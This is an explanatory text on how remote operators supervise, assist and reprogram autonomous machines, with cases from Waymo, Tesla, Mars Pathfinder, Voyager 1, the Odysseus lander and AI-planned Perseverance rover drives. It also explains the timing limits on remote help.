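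In Murphy's definition of supervisory control, based on Sheridan's later work, an operator gives directives from time to time and continually receives information from a computer, which itself "closes an autonomous control loop" through the machine's sensors and motors. The machine therefore makes corrections on the spot, whereas in remote control every correction has to come from the operator over the link.

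The delivery vehicle's operator would order it to pass the branch on the left and then continue along its route. The vehicle would plan a path, wait for a gap in the traffic and steer through it. The operator would watch and could cancel the order.

*Task-Level Authoring for Remote Robot Teleoperation* (Senft, Hagenow and colleagues, 2021) notes that a robot can't carry out an order for an action that isn't in its vocabulary. If the branch blocked the whole road, a remote driver could perhaps nudge it aside with the bumper, but a supervisor could do so only if someone had already programmed the vehicle to push things. The paper adds that longer orders tolerate a poor connection and free the operator for other work, but leave fewer chances to react to surprises. Mars rover operators, for example, have sent a full day's activities at a time.

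He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring*, compared supervisory control with joystick control. Sixteen people in virtual reality used a robot arm to collect rocks on the Moon, sometimes while also responding to sounds. With a joystick, they took an average of 47.7 seconds per rock. When they could look at a rock or a target, press a button and let the arm do the rest, they took 18.4 seconds. Their workload scores fell from 32.5 to 18.3 out of 100. Nearly three quarters of the time saved came from grasping. However, when a rock had to go in a precise spot, people placed it more accurately with the joystick.

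The simulator gave the arm each rock's exact position, so the arm never mistook a shadow for a rock. He and his colleagues set it up this way to study the division of labour separately from errors in perception. Their experiment doesn't cover failures of perception, which are often why a machine needs a human fallback.

An older experiment suggests that the advantage can reverse as the work gets harder. In *Levels of Automation for a Mobile Robot Teleoperated by a Caregiver* (Olatunji, Kiselev and colleagues, 2021), 20 people operated a telepresence robot in a mock apartment to check on a resident. In one mode, they steered and the robot slowed near obstacles. In the other, they chose a destination and the robot found its own way. Choosing a destination worked better for simple tasks, and steering for complex ones.

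Household robots can also hand over just one part of a chore to a remote operator. *Evaluation of Impression Difference of a Domestic Mobile Manipulator* (2025) describes an experiment in which a robot fetched objects. An operator drew a line on the camera image to indicate the right object and sent the robot its instructions. The person waiting for the object didn't know about the operator. Recognising an unfamiliar object among others on a shelf can be the hardest part of fetching it, and a person can do it in a moment.

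### Remote assistance

In remote assistance, the machine keeps its task and control of its motion, and the operator supplies something it lacks. SAE J3016 defines this as the event-driven provision of "information or advice" to a driverless vehicle so that it can continue a trip when it meets a situation it can't manage. The delivery vehicle might send images and a proposed path across the solid line, and request approval to take it. Once the operator approves, the vehicle still controls its timing, speed and steering, and waits if a van is coming the other way.

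A supervisor gives a machine its task and stays with it until the task is done, whereas a remote assistant fills one gap in the machine's reasoning and may then turn to another vehicle. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the remote assistant's role at Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, to that of a dispatcher advising human truck drivers.

Advice can take several forms, even for the same obstacle. Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, asked 23 people with no experience of the job to guide simulated cars through roadworks in three ways: choosing one of the paths the car offered, clicking a series of points for it to follow, or drawing its path with the mouse. They handled one to four cars at once and had two minutes to get them all through.

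| Way of advising | Workload (20-point scale, lower is better) | Usability (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an offered path | 6.1 | 82.5 |
| Clicking points | 8.0 | 65.2 |
| Drawing a path | 9.7 | 58.5 |

People also kept the cars closer to the middle of the lane when they chose from offered paths. *Human-Aided Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles through Teleoperation and Arbitration Graphs* (2025) favours the same approach, partly because operator mistakes then carry less risk.

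But a person can choose an offered path only if the car can still produce a good one. Colley and colleagues assumed that it could, and lacked only legal permission or enough confidence to proceed. The delivery vehicle is in that position. A car that has misread the whole scene would offer three bad paths. Tener and Lanir similarly assume that the vehicle can recognise in most cases why it is stuck. Their interface lets operators issue commands such as "Bypass from Left", and the software uses that reason to decide which commands to display.

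Operators may use the same equipment for remote assistance and remote driving. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) proposes distinguishing the two by where the operator's input enters the vehicle's software. Input is assistance if it enters where the software interprets the scene or plans a path, and driving if it goes straight to the steering, brakes or motor controllers. An operator could therefore assist with a steering wheel. For example, if a car can't tell whether a dark patch ahead is an object or a shadow, the operator could "drive" over the patch on the screen, and the car's software would treat that only as evidence that the patch is harmless.

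### What each form hands over

The table sets the four forms against the functions of deliberation. It leaves out learning, which mostly happens after the event.

| Function | Remote control | Shared control | Supervisory control | Remote assistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reasoning: is the task still worth doing? | Person | Person | Person | Machine, unless it asks |
| Planning: which actions, in what order? | Person | Both | Person chooses tasks, machine plans movements | Machine, with a choice or approval from the person |
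| Acting: how to perform each step? | Person | Both | Machine | Machine |
| Observing: what is out there? | Person, through the machine's sensors | Both | Both | Machine, with help on the point in question |
| Monitoring: is it going as expected? | Person | Both | Machine checks movements, person checks results | Mostly machine |

Real systems mix these forms. Tener and Lanir propose a workstation with a steering wheel for merging into heavy traffic and a tablet for sending commands that get the vehicle past a fixed obstacle.

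The table poses a problem for the argument that a human fallback can replace onboard reasoning. A machine that can barely deliberate can use only remote control, because every other form of teleoperation relies on the machine to plan or carry out something. Remote assistance leaves the most work to the machine and the least to the operator. A robotaxi that can act on a one-word answer already does nearly all the deliberation that the fallback was supposed to replace. Its operator does only a small part, though the rest may depend on it.

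### A Waymo request, step by step

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked several companies how their remote assistance worked. Waymo's reply of 17 February, signed by its head of operations, Ryan McNamara, describes what happens when one of its cars sends a request for help.

When the car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request. It may do so even when it could confidently proceed without an answer. Software matches the request with an available agent who is trained and certified for that kind of question. The questions range from whether a car is clean to how it should get around an obstacle.

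The car continues to make its own decisions, whether moving or stopped, while the agent looks at the request. Agents usually answer within seconds, but Waymo says that cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests before an agent answers.

If an answer arrives in time, the car may accept or reject it. In one of Waymo's examples, an agent suggested a path, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to ride into that path. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make space, then rejoined the road at the agent's suggestion. After helping a car, an agent returns to a pool to await a request from any car in the fleet. A senior team in the United States deals with collisions, police and towing.

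A request for help tests the human fallback only when the car waits for an answer, as some cars did at the dark traffic lights in San Francisco. If the car resolves the request itself, human help makes no difference to the outcome.

Waymo says it has never used remote driving. It does have a tool for moving a car that has stopped in the outer lane of a fast road, next to the shoulder. A member of the senior team can prompt the car to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, with the wheels at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

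### Tesla, Aurora and Zoox

Tesla lets its operators do more. According to its reply of 26 March, they help only when the car or a passenger requests help, and may then advise the car or change its path. They can also move it a short way forwards or backwards, reboot its systems or give it a new destination.

If everything else fails, a Tesla operator may drive the car remotely. The operator can take control only at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits its speed to 10 mph. Before accepting commands, the system checks the connection quality and the car's condition. Tesla says remote driving is rare and is meant to move a car out of a bad position without waiting for a police officer or an employee to reach it.

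The speed limits greatly reduce the risks of remote driving, but they also restrict it to cars that have nearly stopped. If a Tesla is in trouble at 60 mph, its software has to slow it down before an operator can do anything.

Aurora's trucks have no function for remote steering, braking or acceleration. A truck follows a remote suggestion only when it finds a safe way to do so. If nobody answers its request for advice, the truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

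Zoox, a robotaxi company, calls its remote assistants "TeleGuidance tacticians". According to its reply of 3 March, they can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up and see what the car plans to do next. A tactician may assess the scene or suggest a path, and the car decides whether and how to use the suggestion. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) raises the problem that guidance has to reach a vehicle in a form it can interpret safely and without ambiguity. Seeing the car's plan should help with this, because a tactician who sees the plan change after giving advice has some evidence that the car interpreted it as intended.

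### Whether advice is only advice

The companies insist that their staff advise and don't drive, as Waymo does in *Advice, not control* (2026). In 2025, Waymo had an outside firm, TÜV SÜD, audit whether its agents' work met the industry's definition of remote assistance, and Waymo says the audit confirmed that it did.

Waymo's description of its ordinary requests is accurate by the test that Shi and colleagues propose, because the answers feed into the car's planning and the car does the driving. The car's ability to refuse an answer is also a real safeguard, as the cyclist example shows.

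That safeguard is limited, however, because a vehicle can refuse advice only over problems it can detect. Suppose a power cable came down with the branch and lies across the oncoming lane, too thin for the delivery vehicle's sensors to pick up. If the operator also misses the cable and approves the path, the vehicle will check for traffic, find none and drive over it.

A truck driver reversing towards a wall with a colleague waving from behind is in much the same position. The driver has the pedals and can stop at any time, but can't see the wall, so if the colleague misjudges the distance, the truck hits it. The colleague's judgement is therefore more than a suggestion, even though the colleague isn't driving.

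Advice can even weaken the car's own protection. Shi and colleagues note that an operator who tells a car that an area is drivable may cause it to ignore an object it had correctly detected there. They conclude that the operator has to keep watching whenever advice takes a car outside its operational design domain. That is hard to reconcile with a system in which agents spend a few seconds on a request and return to a pool. May Mobility, another company that replied to Markey, writes that its agents can approve choices that may take a vehicle "outside of its pre-approved driving behavior", in which case they give permission as well as information.

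The boundary between remote driving and remote assistance is also unsettled. Colley and colleagues class drawing a path with a mouse as remote assistance, but acknowledge that an earlier survey classed it as remote driving. Waymo's 2 mph tool is also borderline, because the operator prompts a movement whose speed and steering angle are already fixed. It resembles the nudge that Tesla lists among its ordinary commands.

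"Advice" is therefore a fair term in that the car moves itself, but it doesn't specify who made the decision. The person made it if the car acted on an answer it couldn't have reached or checked, even if that answer was a single click, whereas the car made it if it could have proceeded without an answer. When the person decides, the fallback argument holds only if they see enough and decide correctly, as with a remote driver. The car must also accept good advice, because it will stay where it is if it wrongly refuses.

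Markey asked companies what proportion of remote sessions led to human input that altered a vehicle's driving plan, which would show how often people decide in this sense. Waymo and May Mobility declined to give the figure, calling it confidential business information. Aurora replied only that the frequency of assistance varies, and Tesla did not address the question in its published answers.

Motional, a robotaxi company, reported that about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual fixed obstacles, such as a branch in the road. By March 2026, after improvements in how its cars change lanes and avoid obstacles, the share had fallen to about 6 per cent. These are shares of an undisclosed total, so they don't show whether Motional's cars need less help overall. They do suggest that its cars now handle most fixed obstacles themselves and that its remote agents mostly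 deal with other questions.

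## Reprogramming the machine for its next attempt

Motional's cars got better at passing branches because engineers reprogrammed them between trips. Reprogramming can involve extensive changes to a machine's software or just a new route for one afternoon.

### Four depths of change

The smallest change is a new sequence of commands. The mower's owner could have it mow the bank last, when the grass has dried. The mower would use only actions it can already perform, in a new order.

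A parameter is a setting that the existing code reads, such as the tilt at which the mower turns back. Lowering that angle from 18 to 15 degrees takes a few seconds, and the mower's other rules stay the same. New code changes the rules themselves. For example, the manufacturer could write a routine that backs the mower straight down the slope whenever its wheels slip.

Retraining is the deepest form of reprogramming. If a neural network steers the mower, the manufacturer can add recordings of wet banks to the training data and retrain the network. Nobody programs the new behaviour directly, and retraining may also change how the mower drives on flat grass.

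Deeper changes can achieve more, but they take longer and their effects are harder to predict, so engineers often start with a shallow one. After its cars had trouble with flooded roads, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated the maps in every affected car by 20 April 2026, according to NHTSA, while it was still developing a full remedy. Even a shallow change can do a lot of harm, since one wrong sign in a parameter can make a machine steer the wrong way.

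### The reprogramming cycle

Suppose the mower's manufacturer wants to fix the slipping in every garden without sending anyone out. This takes seven steps, most of which depend on something in the mower or in its link to the manufacturer.

1. Notice the failure. The mower has to register that something went wrong, or at least keep sending enough data for a person to see it.
2. Diagnose the cause. Engineers need a record of what the mower sensed and did, so the mower must have stored one and the link must be able to carry it. Otherwise they have to reproduce the failure on a machine of their own.
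3. Write the change. The engineers need accurate documents, and the mower needs spare memory and software that it can alter.
4. Test the change on a copy, which may be a second mower or a simulation. The link can be idle during this step, but the real mower has to stay safe, and the copy has to match it in every respect that affects the result.
5. Send the change. The link may lose or corrupt part of the message, so the mower should check the whole of it before using any. A common method is a checksum, a number calculated from the contents, which the mower calculates again on arrival.
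6. Verify the result. The mower reports which version it is running and, ideally, tries out the new behaviour somewhere harmless before it has to rely on it.
7. Keep a way back. The mower needs a stored copy of the old version and a receiver that still works if the new version crashes. The engineers have to arrange this before they send anything.

The last step matters more the further away the machine is. The mower can still receive a fix if an update breaks its steering, but if an update breaks its radio, somebody may have to fetch it, which is impossible with a distant spacecraft.

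### Mars Pathfinder's resets

After the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft landed in July 1997, its computer began to reset itself. Each reset kept the data already collected but cancelled the rest of that day's commanded activities. Reeves (1997), who led the spacecraft's software team, explained the cause in a widely circulated email, *What really happened on Mars*.

Many tasks shared Pathfinder's one processor, and a task that was ready to run could interrupt any task of lower priority. A high-priority task distributed incoming data to the others, and a low-priority task handled weather measurements. Both sometimes needed the same list of data channels, so the software protected the list with a lock that only one task could hold at a time.

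1. The weather task took the lock.
2. Several medium-priority tasks interrupted the weather task before it could release the lock.
3. The distribution task needed the lock and had to wait for the weather task, which was itself waiting for the medium-priority tasks.
4. A scheduling task, which ran eight times a second, found that the distribution task hadn't finished, treated this as a serious error and reset the computer.

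This is called priority inversion, because medium-priority tasks held up a high-priority one. The usual remedy is priority inheritance, which Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky had analysed in *Priority Inheritance Protocols* (1990). A low-priority task runs at the higher priority while it holds a lock that a high-priority task is waiting for. With inheritance, Pathfinder's weather task would finish with the list and release the lock before the medium-priority tasks could interrupt it, then go back to its normal priority.

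The engineers had left a tracing tool in the flight software to record what each task was doing. It produced too much data to send from Mars, so they ran the same activities repeatedly on a copy in the laboratory. The failure recurred in less than 18 hours, and the trace made the cause obvious.

Pathfinder's operating system already offered priority inheritance, but its maker, Wind River, had switched it off by default to save processing time. The engineers could change a setting instead of writing a new mechanism, but the setting applied to every lock of that type created afterwards, including many that had caused no trouble. Wind River analysed the effect on speed and on the mechanism itself, and the Pathfinder team analysed and tested the effect on everything else. The team then sent only the differences between the old and new software, which a special program on the spacecraft checked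 and applied.

Reeves admits that his team had seen the problem before landing. They couldn't reproduce it, and they gave it low priority because they knew the spacecraft could survive a reset. They had also tested with what they took to be the highest likely data rates, but the radio link from Mars was so good that the actual rates were "better than we could have ever imagined" and took Pathfinder outside the conditions they had tested.

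### Voyager 1's broken memory

On 14 November 2023 the Voyager 1 probe, launched in 1977, stopped sending readable data. It still received commands and otherwise seemed to work normally. The fault was in the one of its three computers that packages scientific and engineering data for transmission, so the engineers had lost the information they would normally use to diagnose a fault.

NASA (2024) reports that engineers got around this in early March by sending a "poke" command, which prompted the computer to send back a readout of its memory. About 3 per cent of the memory was corrupt, probably because a single chip had failed. Universe Today reports that the engineers also had to consult old documents and manuals for the onboard computers.

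Nobody could repair the chip, and no single free stretch of memory was large enough for the code it had held. The team therefore split the code into sections, put them in different places and adjusted them to work together. It also had to update every reference to the old locations. For example, if code moves from address 500 to address 900, any instruction to continue at 500 has to be changed to 900.

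The team began with the code that packages engineering data, which it sent on 18 April 2024. A signal takes about 22.5 hours each way, so the reply came on 20 April, with the first readable engineering data in five months. The team then moved the remaining code, and in June NASA announced that all four of the probe's working instruments were sending usable data again.

Starting with the engineering data was sensible because those data would show whether the method worked. If it had failed, the team would have been in about the same position as before, with a probe that could still receive commands.

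### Odysseus and the unread sensor

Intuitive Machines landed its Odysseus spacecraft on the Moon on 22 February 2024, after its engineers had reprogrammed it repeatedly over the previous week. *Getting Back Up*, by Crain, Fischer and colleagues, gives the company's own account.

Odysseus had its first problem soon after launch. Its star tracker, a camera that works out the spacecraft's orientation from the stars, reports four numbers that together should form a vector of length 1. The software rejected any reading whose length was off by more than 0.002, and in flight the readings were off by 0.003. With these readings rejected, Odysseus couldn't turn its solar panels to the Sun, and it was using more power than it generated.

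The engineers wrote a patch but had never practised installing one in flight, so they first commanded Odysseus to turn as if its own estimate of its orientation were correct, watched for when the panels produced nearly full power, and sent it a target based on that. These commands made the spacecraft safe, and the patch worked when it was installed later. For its next lander, Athena, the company made the limit a parameter that operators could change without new code.

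Next, the main engine pushed Odysseus off to one side. Engineers changed a parameter, which gave a good third burn, and also installed new flight-control software. But data from the burn showed that the real cause was a wrong sign in another parameter, so the team corrected the sign and went back to the original software. Installing the new software had meant resetting the computer, which unexpectedly opened some valves and let out helium that the lander needed to pressurise its fuel tanks. The team therefore had to write, simulate and upload a new descent plan for low helium, which worked.

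The last and most serious problem was with the laser rangefinders Odysseus needed to measure its height during the descent. They could not fire because the spacecraft's wiring left their firing circuit open. The company had tested the lasers on the ground with different wiring, which closed the circuit. The company discovered the fault hours before landing.

Odysseus was also carrying a NASA instrument, the Navigation Doppler Lidar, which measures distance and speed with three laser beams. It was meant only as a secondary source of speed data. The company now asked to use it for height as well, and took an extra orbit to gain an hour and a half to write and upload the software, according to NASA's *Navigation Doppler Lidar (NDL)* (2024). AmericaSpace's *IM-1 Struggles With Communications After Tipping Over* (2024) explains that the engineers also had to allow for beams that pointed in a different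 direction from the rangefinders.

The lidar worked better than expected. Karlgaard, Lugo and colleagues found in *Navigation Doppler Lidar Performance Assessment and Trajectory Reconstruction of the Intuitive Machines* that all three beams gave continuous readings for more than five minutes before touchdown. But the lander's navigation software used none of these readings.

There are three explanations for this. Tim Crain, then the company's chief technology officer, said six days after the landing that the engineers had missed a flag telling the software that the data were valid, SpaceNews reported. According to NASA's slides, the software was also still receiving status flags from the dead rangefinders. According to the company's later paper, the cause was the order of the bytes. Computers store a large number as several bytes, with the most significant byte either first or last. The instrument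 used one order and the navigation software expected the other. Reading a two-byte 1,000 in the wrong order gives 59,395. All three faults could have been present, though the later paper is probably the best guide to which one mattered.

Odysseus therefore had to estimate its height from its cameras and motion sensors. According to The Space Review's *Lessons from the first CLPS lunar landing missions*, it came down at about three metres per second instead of one, while moving sideways at about one metre per second. At least one leg broke and the lander tipped over. It still operated on the surface for 154 hours, more than the 145 the company required, so the mission was at worst a partial failure.

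### Why the lander's patch failed

All three teams understood their problem and had a sound idea for solving it. The Pathfinder and Voyager 1 teams could wait for months if necessary, losing only scientific data, and could have sent another patch if the first had failed. The Odysseus team wrote its patch in hours, and the patch had its first real trial during the descent, when nobody could correct it.

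Odysseus's other patches support this explanation. The same team made them in the same week, but could check the star-tracker patch and the engine parameters in flight, before the landing depended on them. The low-helium plan also had its first real trial at the landing, but the engineers had simulated it and had experience running an engine that way on an earlier test vehicle. The lidar had run for 1.6 hours in a check three days before the landing, and replaying those data through the new software might have revealed the reversed bytes if there had been time.

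Testing on a copy can still miss errors if the copy differs from the machine. The ground wiring for Odysseus's lasers was a poor copy of the flight wiring. A year later, after Athena's first burn had a pointing error of 1.3 per cent, engineers tested new steering parameters in a detailed simulation. The simulation defined the lander's mass slightly differently from the flight software, and the error rose to 3.3 per cent on the next burn. Athena's software was estimating the lander's centre of gravity during that burn and partly corrected the mistake. This estimate was better than the engineers' new parameters, and when they used it for the third burn, the error fell below 1 per cent.

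Athena also shows that more time doesn't guarantee success. The company planned three low orbits instead of one so that it could check the landing sensors. The lasers fired this time, but they returned mostly noise. Adjusting their settings during the descent didn't help, and Athena landed on its side, as Odysseus had. Crain and colleagues suggest that the wiring fault on Odysseus had hidden this second fault. Waiting longer also had a drawback, because Athena had no crater maps for later orbits.

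### One update for a whole fleet

A spacecraft team usually reprograms one machine, whereas a robotaxi company reprograms thousands together because its cars run the same software. If one car has a problem, the company can send the fix to all of them.

Rare faults also appear sooner in a fleet. In October 2025, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA. At that rate, a fault that occurs once in 500,000 miles would occur about four times a week, while a single car driving 650 miles a week would have it about once in 15 years.

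But an update can spread a new fault as widely as a fix. Engineers guard against regressions, in which a change breaks something that used to work, by rerunning old tests on the new software and installing it in a few cars first. Trying it in a few cars catches common faults better than rare ones. If 5 per cent of Waymo's fleet had tried a new version for a week, those cars would have driven about 100,000 miles, with only about an 18 per cent chance of encountering a fault that occurs once every 500,000 miles.

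Waymo's school-bus problem began with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached much of the fleet in mid-September, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had features to stop them getting in the way of priority vehicles, including buses. The release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were blocking it, and drove on while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. The older features caused this only in combination with the new predictions, and tests of each part alone can miss such faults.

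Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. Between 5 and 17 November they installed a correction so that the cars no longer prioritized getting out of a bus's way over staying stopped for it. The company knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions. On 10 December it filed the recall, which in the United States is a formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy. All 3,067 affected vehicles already had the correction.

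### School buses after the update

Waymo cars continued to pass stopped school buses, but not every incident is evidence that the update failed, because some may have involved cars that didn't have it yet. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 incidents in a letter that November, including five that happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. Waymo didn't finish installing the update until 17 November.

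That can't explain an incident on 1 December, described in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. By the middle of January the district had counted 24 incidents, according to Ekbatani (2026) in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, even though Waymo had tested its software with the district's buses in December. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that federal investigators later added an incident on 25 March to their inquiry.

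At least one of these incidents had a different cause. On 12 January a car stopped for a bus and drove on only after a remote agent wrongly told it that the bus had no active signals, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). This could have happened even if the November update worked perfectly. The public record doesn't give a cause for most of the other incidents.

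On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the update was adequate. The agency says most of the incidents it has identified happened after Waymo completed the update (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Philip Koopman had already judged in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall "failed to fully address the issue".

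 He was right that the incidents hadn't stopped, though that leaves open whether the old fault survived or other faults remained.

Most of the incidents could have happened after the update even if they had become less frequent, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo completed the update, while NHTSA's query came almost a year after it. NHTSA hasn't made the total public, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

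School Bus Fleet notes that human drivers commit the vast majority of the thousands of such violations in Austin. But a software fault in one Waymo car is probably present in every Waymo car, whereas one human driver's mistake doesn't mean that other drivers will make it.

### Learning from operators' corrections

Operators' corrections can also become training data. When a person takes over, the machine records what they do, and engineers use the recording to retrain the machine.

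A robot that learns only by copying recordings of people doing a task well learns little about how to recover from its own mistakes, because the recordings rarely include any. One small error takes it into an unfamiliar situation, where it is more likely to make another.

Suppose a task has T steps and the robot has a small chance ε of making an error at each one. In the worst case it never recovers, so its first error spoils that step and every later one. The average number of spoiled steps is about εT²/2, compared with εT if the robot always recovers at once. With 100 steps and a 1 in 1,000 chance of error at each step, that is about 5 spoiled steps per attempt, compared with 0.1.

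Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) addressed this in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Their method, DAgger, has an expert supply the right action for situations that the robot itself gets into. In a later version, HG-DAgger (Kelly and colleagues, 2019), the person decides when to take control:

1. Train the robot on recordings of people doing the task.
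2. Let the robot attempt the task while a person watches.
3. When the robot is heading for a failure, the person takes over and steers it back to a good position.
4. Record each situation during the takeover, together with the action the person chose.
5. Add these records to all the earlier data and train the robot again on the whole collection.
6. Test the new version and repeat from step 2 until takeovers are rare enough.

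Keeping the earlier data in step 5 reduces the risk that the robot will forget how to do the ordinary task as it learns to recover from mistakes.

Newer methods also let the robot learn from its own successes and failures. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Luo and colleagues had people correct robot arms during jobs such as inserting computer parts and fitting a timing belt. After 1 to 2.5 hours of training on each job, the robots succeeded almost every time. On average, they succeeded about twice as often and worked 1.8 times as fast as robots that learned by imitation. The robotics company Physical Intelligence also combined corrections with practice in *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025), on jobs including folding laundry and making espresso. On some of the hardest jobs, its robot got more than twice as much done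 per hour and failed about half as often. Neither result shows how much of the gain came from the corrections alone.

A correction shows the robot what to do but not why. If an operator steers a delivery vehicle around a puddle because a child is playing beside it, the vehicle may learn to avoid puddles. It will also learn an operator's mistakes unless someone removes them from the data. Because retraining can change any of its behaviour, engineers need to repeat their old tests each time.

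### Programs written by AI

In the spacecraft cases, people diagnosed the fault and wrote the change. AI models can now do much of this work for some machines.

In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* experiment (2025), eight company researchers with no robotics expertise split into two teams and tried to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. The team that could use Anthropic's model Claude took about half as long as the other.

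In June 2026 a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, did the programming alone (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026, *Project Fetch*). It took 9 minutes and 35 seconds on the four tasks that both human teams had completed, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without it. Opus 4.7 also wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot dog, typed the first instruction and approved the model's commands and its move to each new task.

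The model got the dog behind the ball but couldn't control the push well enough to bring the ball back. People with a controller could do this after some practice, because they saw where the ball went and adjusted the next push. The model was much faster than people at writing programs between attempts, but worse than a person with a controller at correcting the dog's movements during an attempt. That may change, since a researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetched the ball, and Ilie and colleagues think the model could do so with more time and better supporting software.

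Unlike a robot dog in a warehouse, the Perseverance rover on Mars may not be able to try again after a bad program. In December 2025, it completed two drives that Claude had planned, of 210 and 246 metres. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) gave Claude experience from years of rover driving, orbital images and slope data. Claude identified hazards such as boulders and sand ripples, built a route out of ten-metre segments, then criticised and revised its draft. It wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

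The phrase "without the input of human route planners", from JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), applies only to the first draft of the route. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, the engineers ran the plan through a simulation that checked more than 500,000 variables, and rover drivers then made minor changes. Ground-level images that Claude hadn't seen showed the sand ripples beside a narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers divided that part of the route more finely.

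People still chose the goal for these drives, decided what information Claude should have, and checked the result. Claude did most of the planning, and the rover steered itself around obstacles between the points on the route. The person working with the robot dog did even less, only setting the goal and giving a series of approvals.

This changes the argument for leaving deliberation out of a machine. Ghallab and colleagues required a person who could take over deliberation outside the envelope, but a model on a computer elsewhere can now do that reasoning, so the machine still doesn't need to do it on board. The person's contribution then depends on whether they can detect a bad plan before approving it. The rover drivers could, because they had images that Claude lacked and time to study them. The engineers expect Claude to halve route-planning time, and the drivers' check will remain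 useful only if enough of the remaining time goes into studying the ground.

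## How long the machine must manage alone before help arrives

Rover drivers could take their time over the drives that Claude planned for Perseverance, because a parked rover stays safe while people think. A robotaxi entering a closed freeway lane may reach the road workers within seconds. Either machine can rely on a person only if help arrives while the machine is still safe:

signal out + wait for an operator + understanding + decision + signal back < time the machine can stay safe

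The machine sends a request, usually with some camera images, and waits until an operator is free, which may take a while if many machines request help at once. The operator then has to work out what is happening, choose a response and enter it, and the response has to travel back. It should arrive with some time to spare, because the machine also needs time to act on it. If the machine detects its difficulty late, it has already used up part of the time it can safely manage alone before it sends the request.

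The right-hand side depends on the machine and its location. The mower on its bank can wait until its owner comes home from work. *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Zilberstein, 2015) mentions a related measure, neglect time, which is how long a person can ignore a request before the machine's performance falls below some threshold.

### A worked example

Suppose a signal takes 250 milliseconds each way, and an operator is immediately available and needs one second to understand the scene and decide. The exchange takes 1.5 seconds, during which a vehicle travels about 6.7 metres at 10 mph or about 44 metres at 65 mph. If the operator decides to stop the vehicle, firm braking from 65 mph takes roughly another 60 metres.

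One second is an optimistic assumption, because an alert driver needs about that long to brake for something on a road they are already watching, and a remote operator starts with no knowledge of the street. Zilberstein cites research in which ordinary drivers failed to slow down enough for a bend unless they looked across it about five to eight seconds before reaching it. Waymo told Markey that its average time from request to answer, including the time to send both signals, is "a matter of seconds". If that means five seconds, a car at 65 mph covers 145 metres before the answer arrives.

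No plausible improvement in the network would make much difference. Cutting the signal time from 250 to 150 ms each way saves 0.2 seconds, or about six metres at 65 mph. A car on a freeway must therefore handle anything urgent by itself.

### The delays that companies report

Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies for their average and worst-case delays, and the table uses the figures his office published in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Each round-trip figure is the sum of the delays in the two directions, assuming they are equal where a company gave a single figure.

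| Company | Typical delay, one way | Round trip | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 200 to 280 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | 300 ms | No figure |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms | 500 ms | No figure |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 400 ms | No figure |
| Motional | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms to it | 380 ms | No figure |
| Zoox | No figure | No figure | 333 ms |

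Aurora and Tesla gave neither kind of figure.

Motional's signals are probably slower from the vehicle than to it because the vehicle sends video, while the operator sends back only a short message. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) reports a similar imbalance on a real wireless network, with delays of about 300 ms from the vehicle and 100 ms to it.

The worst-case delay matters more than the typical one because every answer must reach the machine in time. May Mobility's worst case is about four times its typical delay. Most of the companies published no worst case, so outsiders cannot check whether they meet the timing condition when the network is bad.

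Markey's office criticised Waymo for using staff in the Philippines, partly because the delay is two-thirds longer than from its US centres. Waymo replied that distance matters much less than the route through the network, and that the 250 ms delay is no longer than a blink. The longer delay adds only 0.2 seconds to an exchange that lasts several seconds, though it would matter far more if Waymo's staff drove the cars. Tesla's staff can sometimes drive its cars, so its missing delay figures matter more than Waymo's extra delay.

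### Where the 300-millisecond limit comes from

Markey's office says research suggests that a delay of "only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous". The office cites a driving-simulator experiment that Stefan Neumeier and colleagues published in 2019, which Neumeier (2023) also describes in his thesis, *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday’s Traffic Scenarios*.

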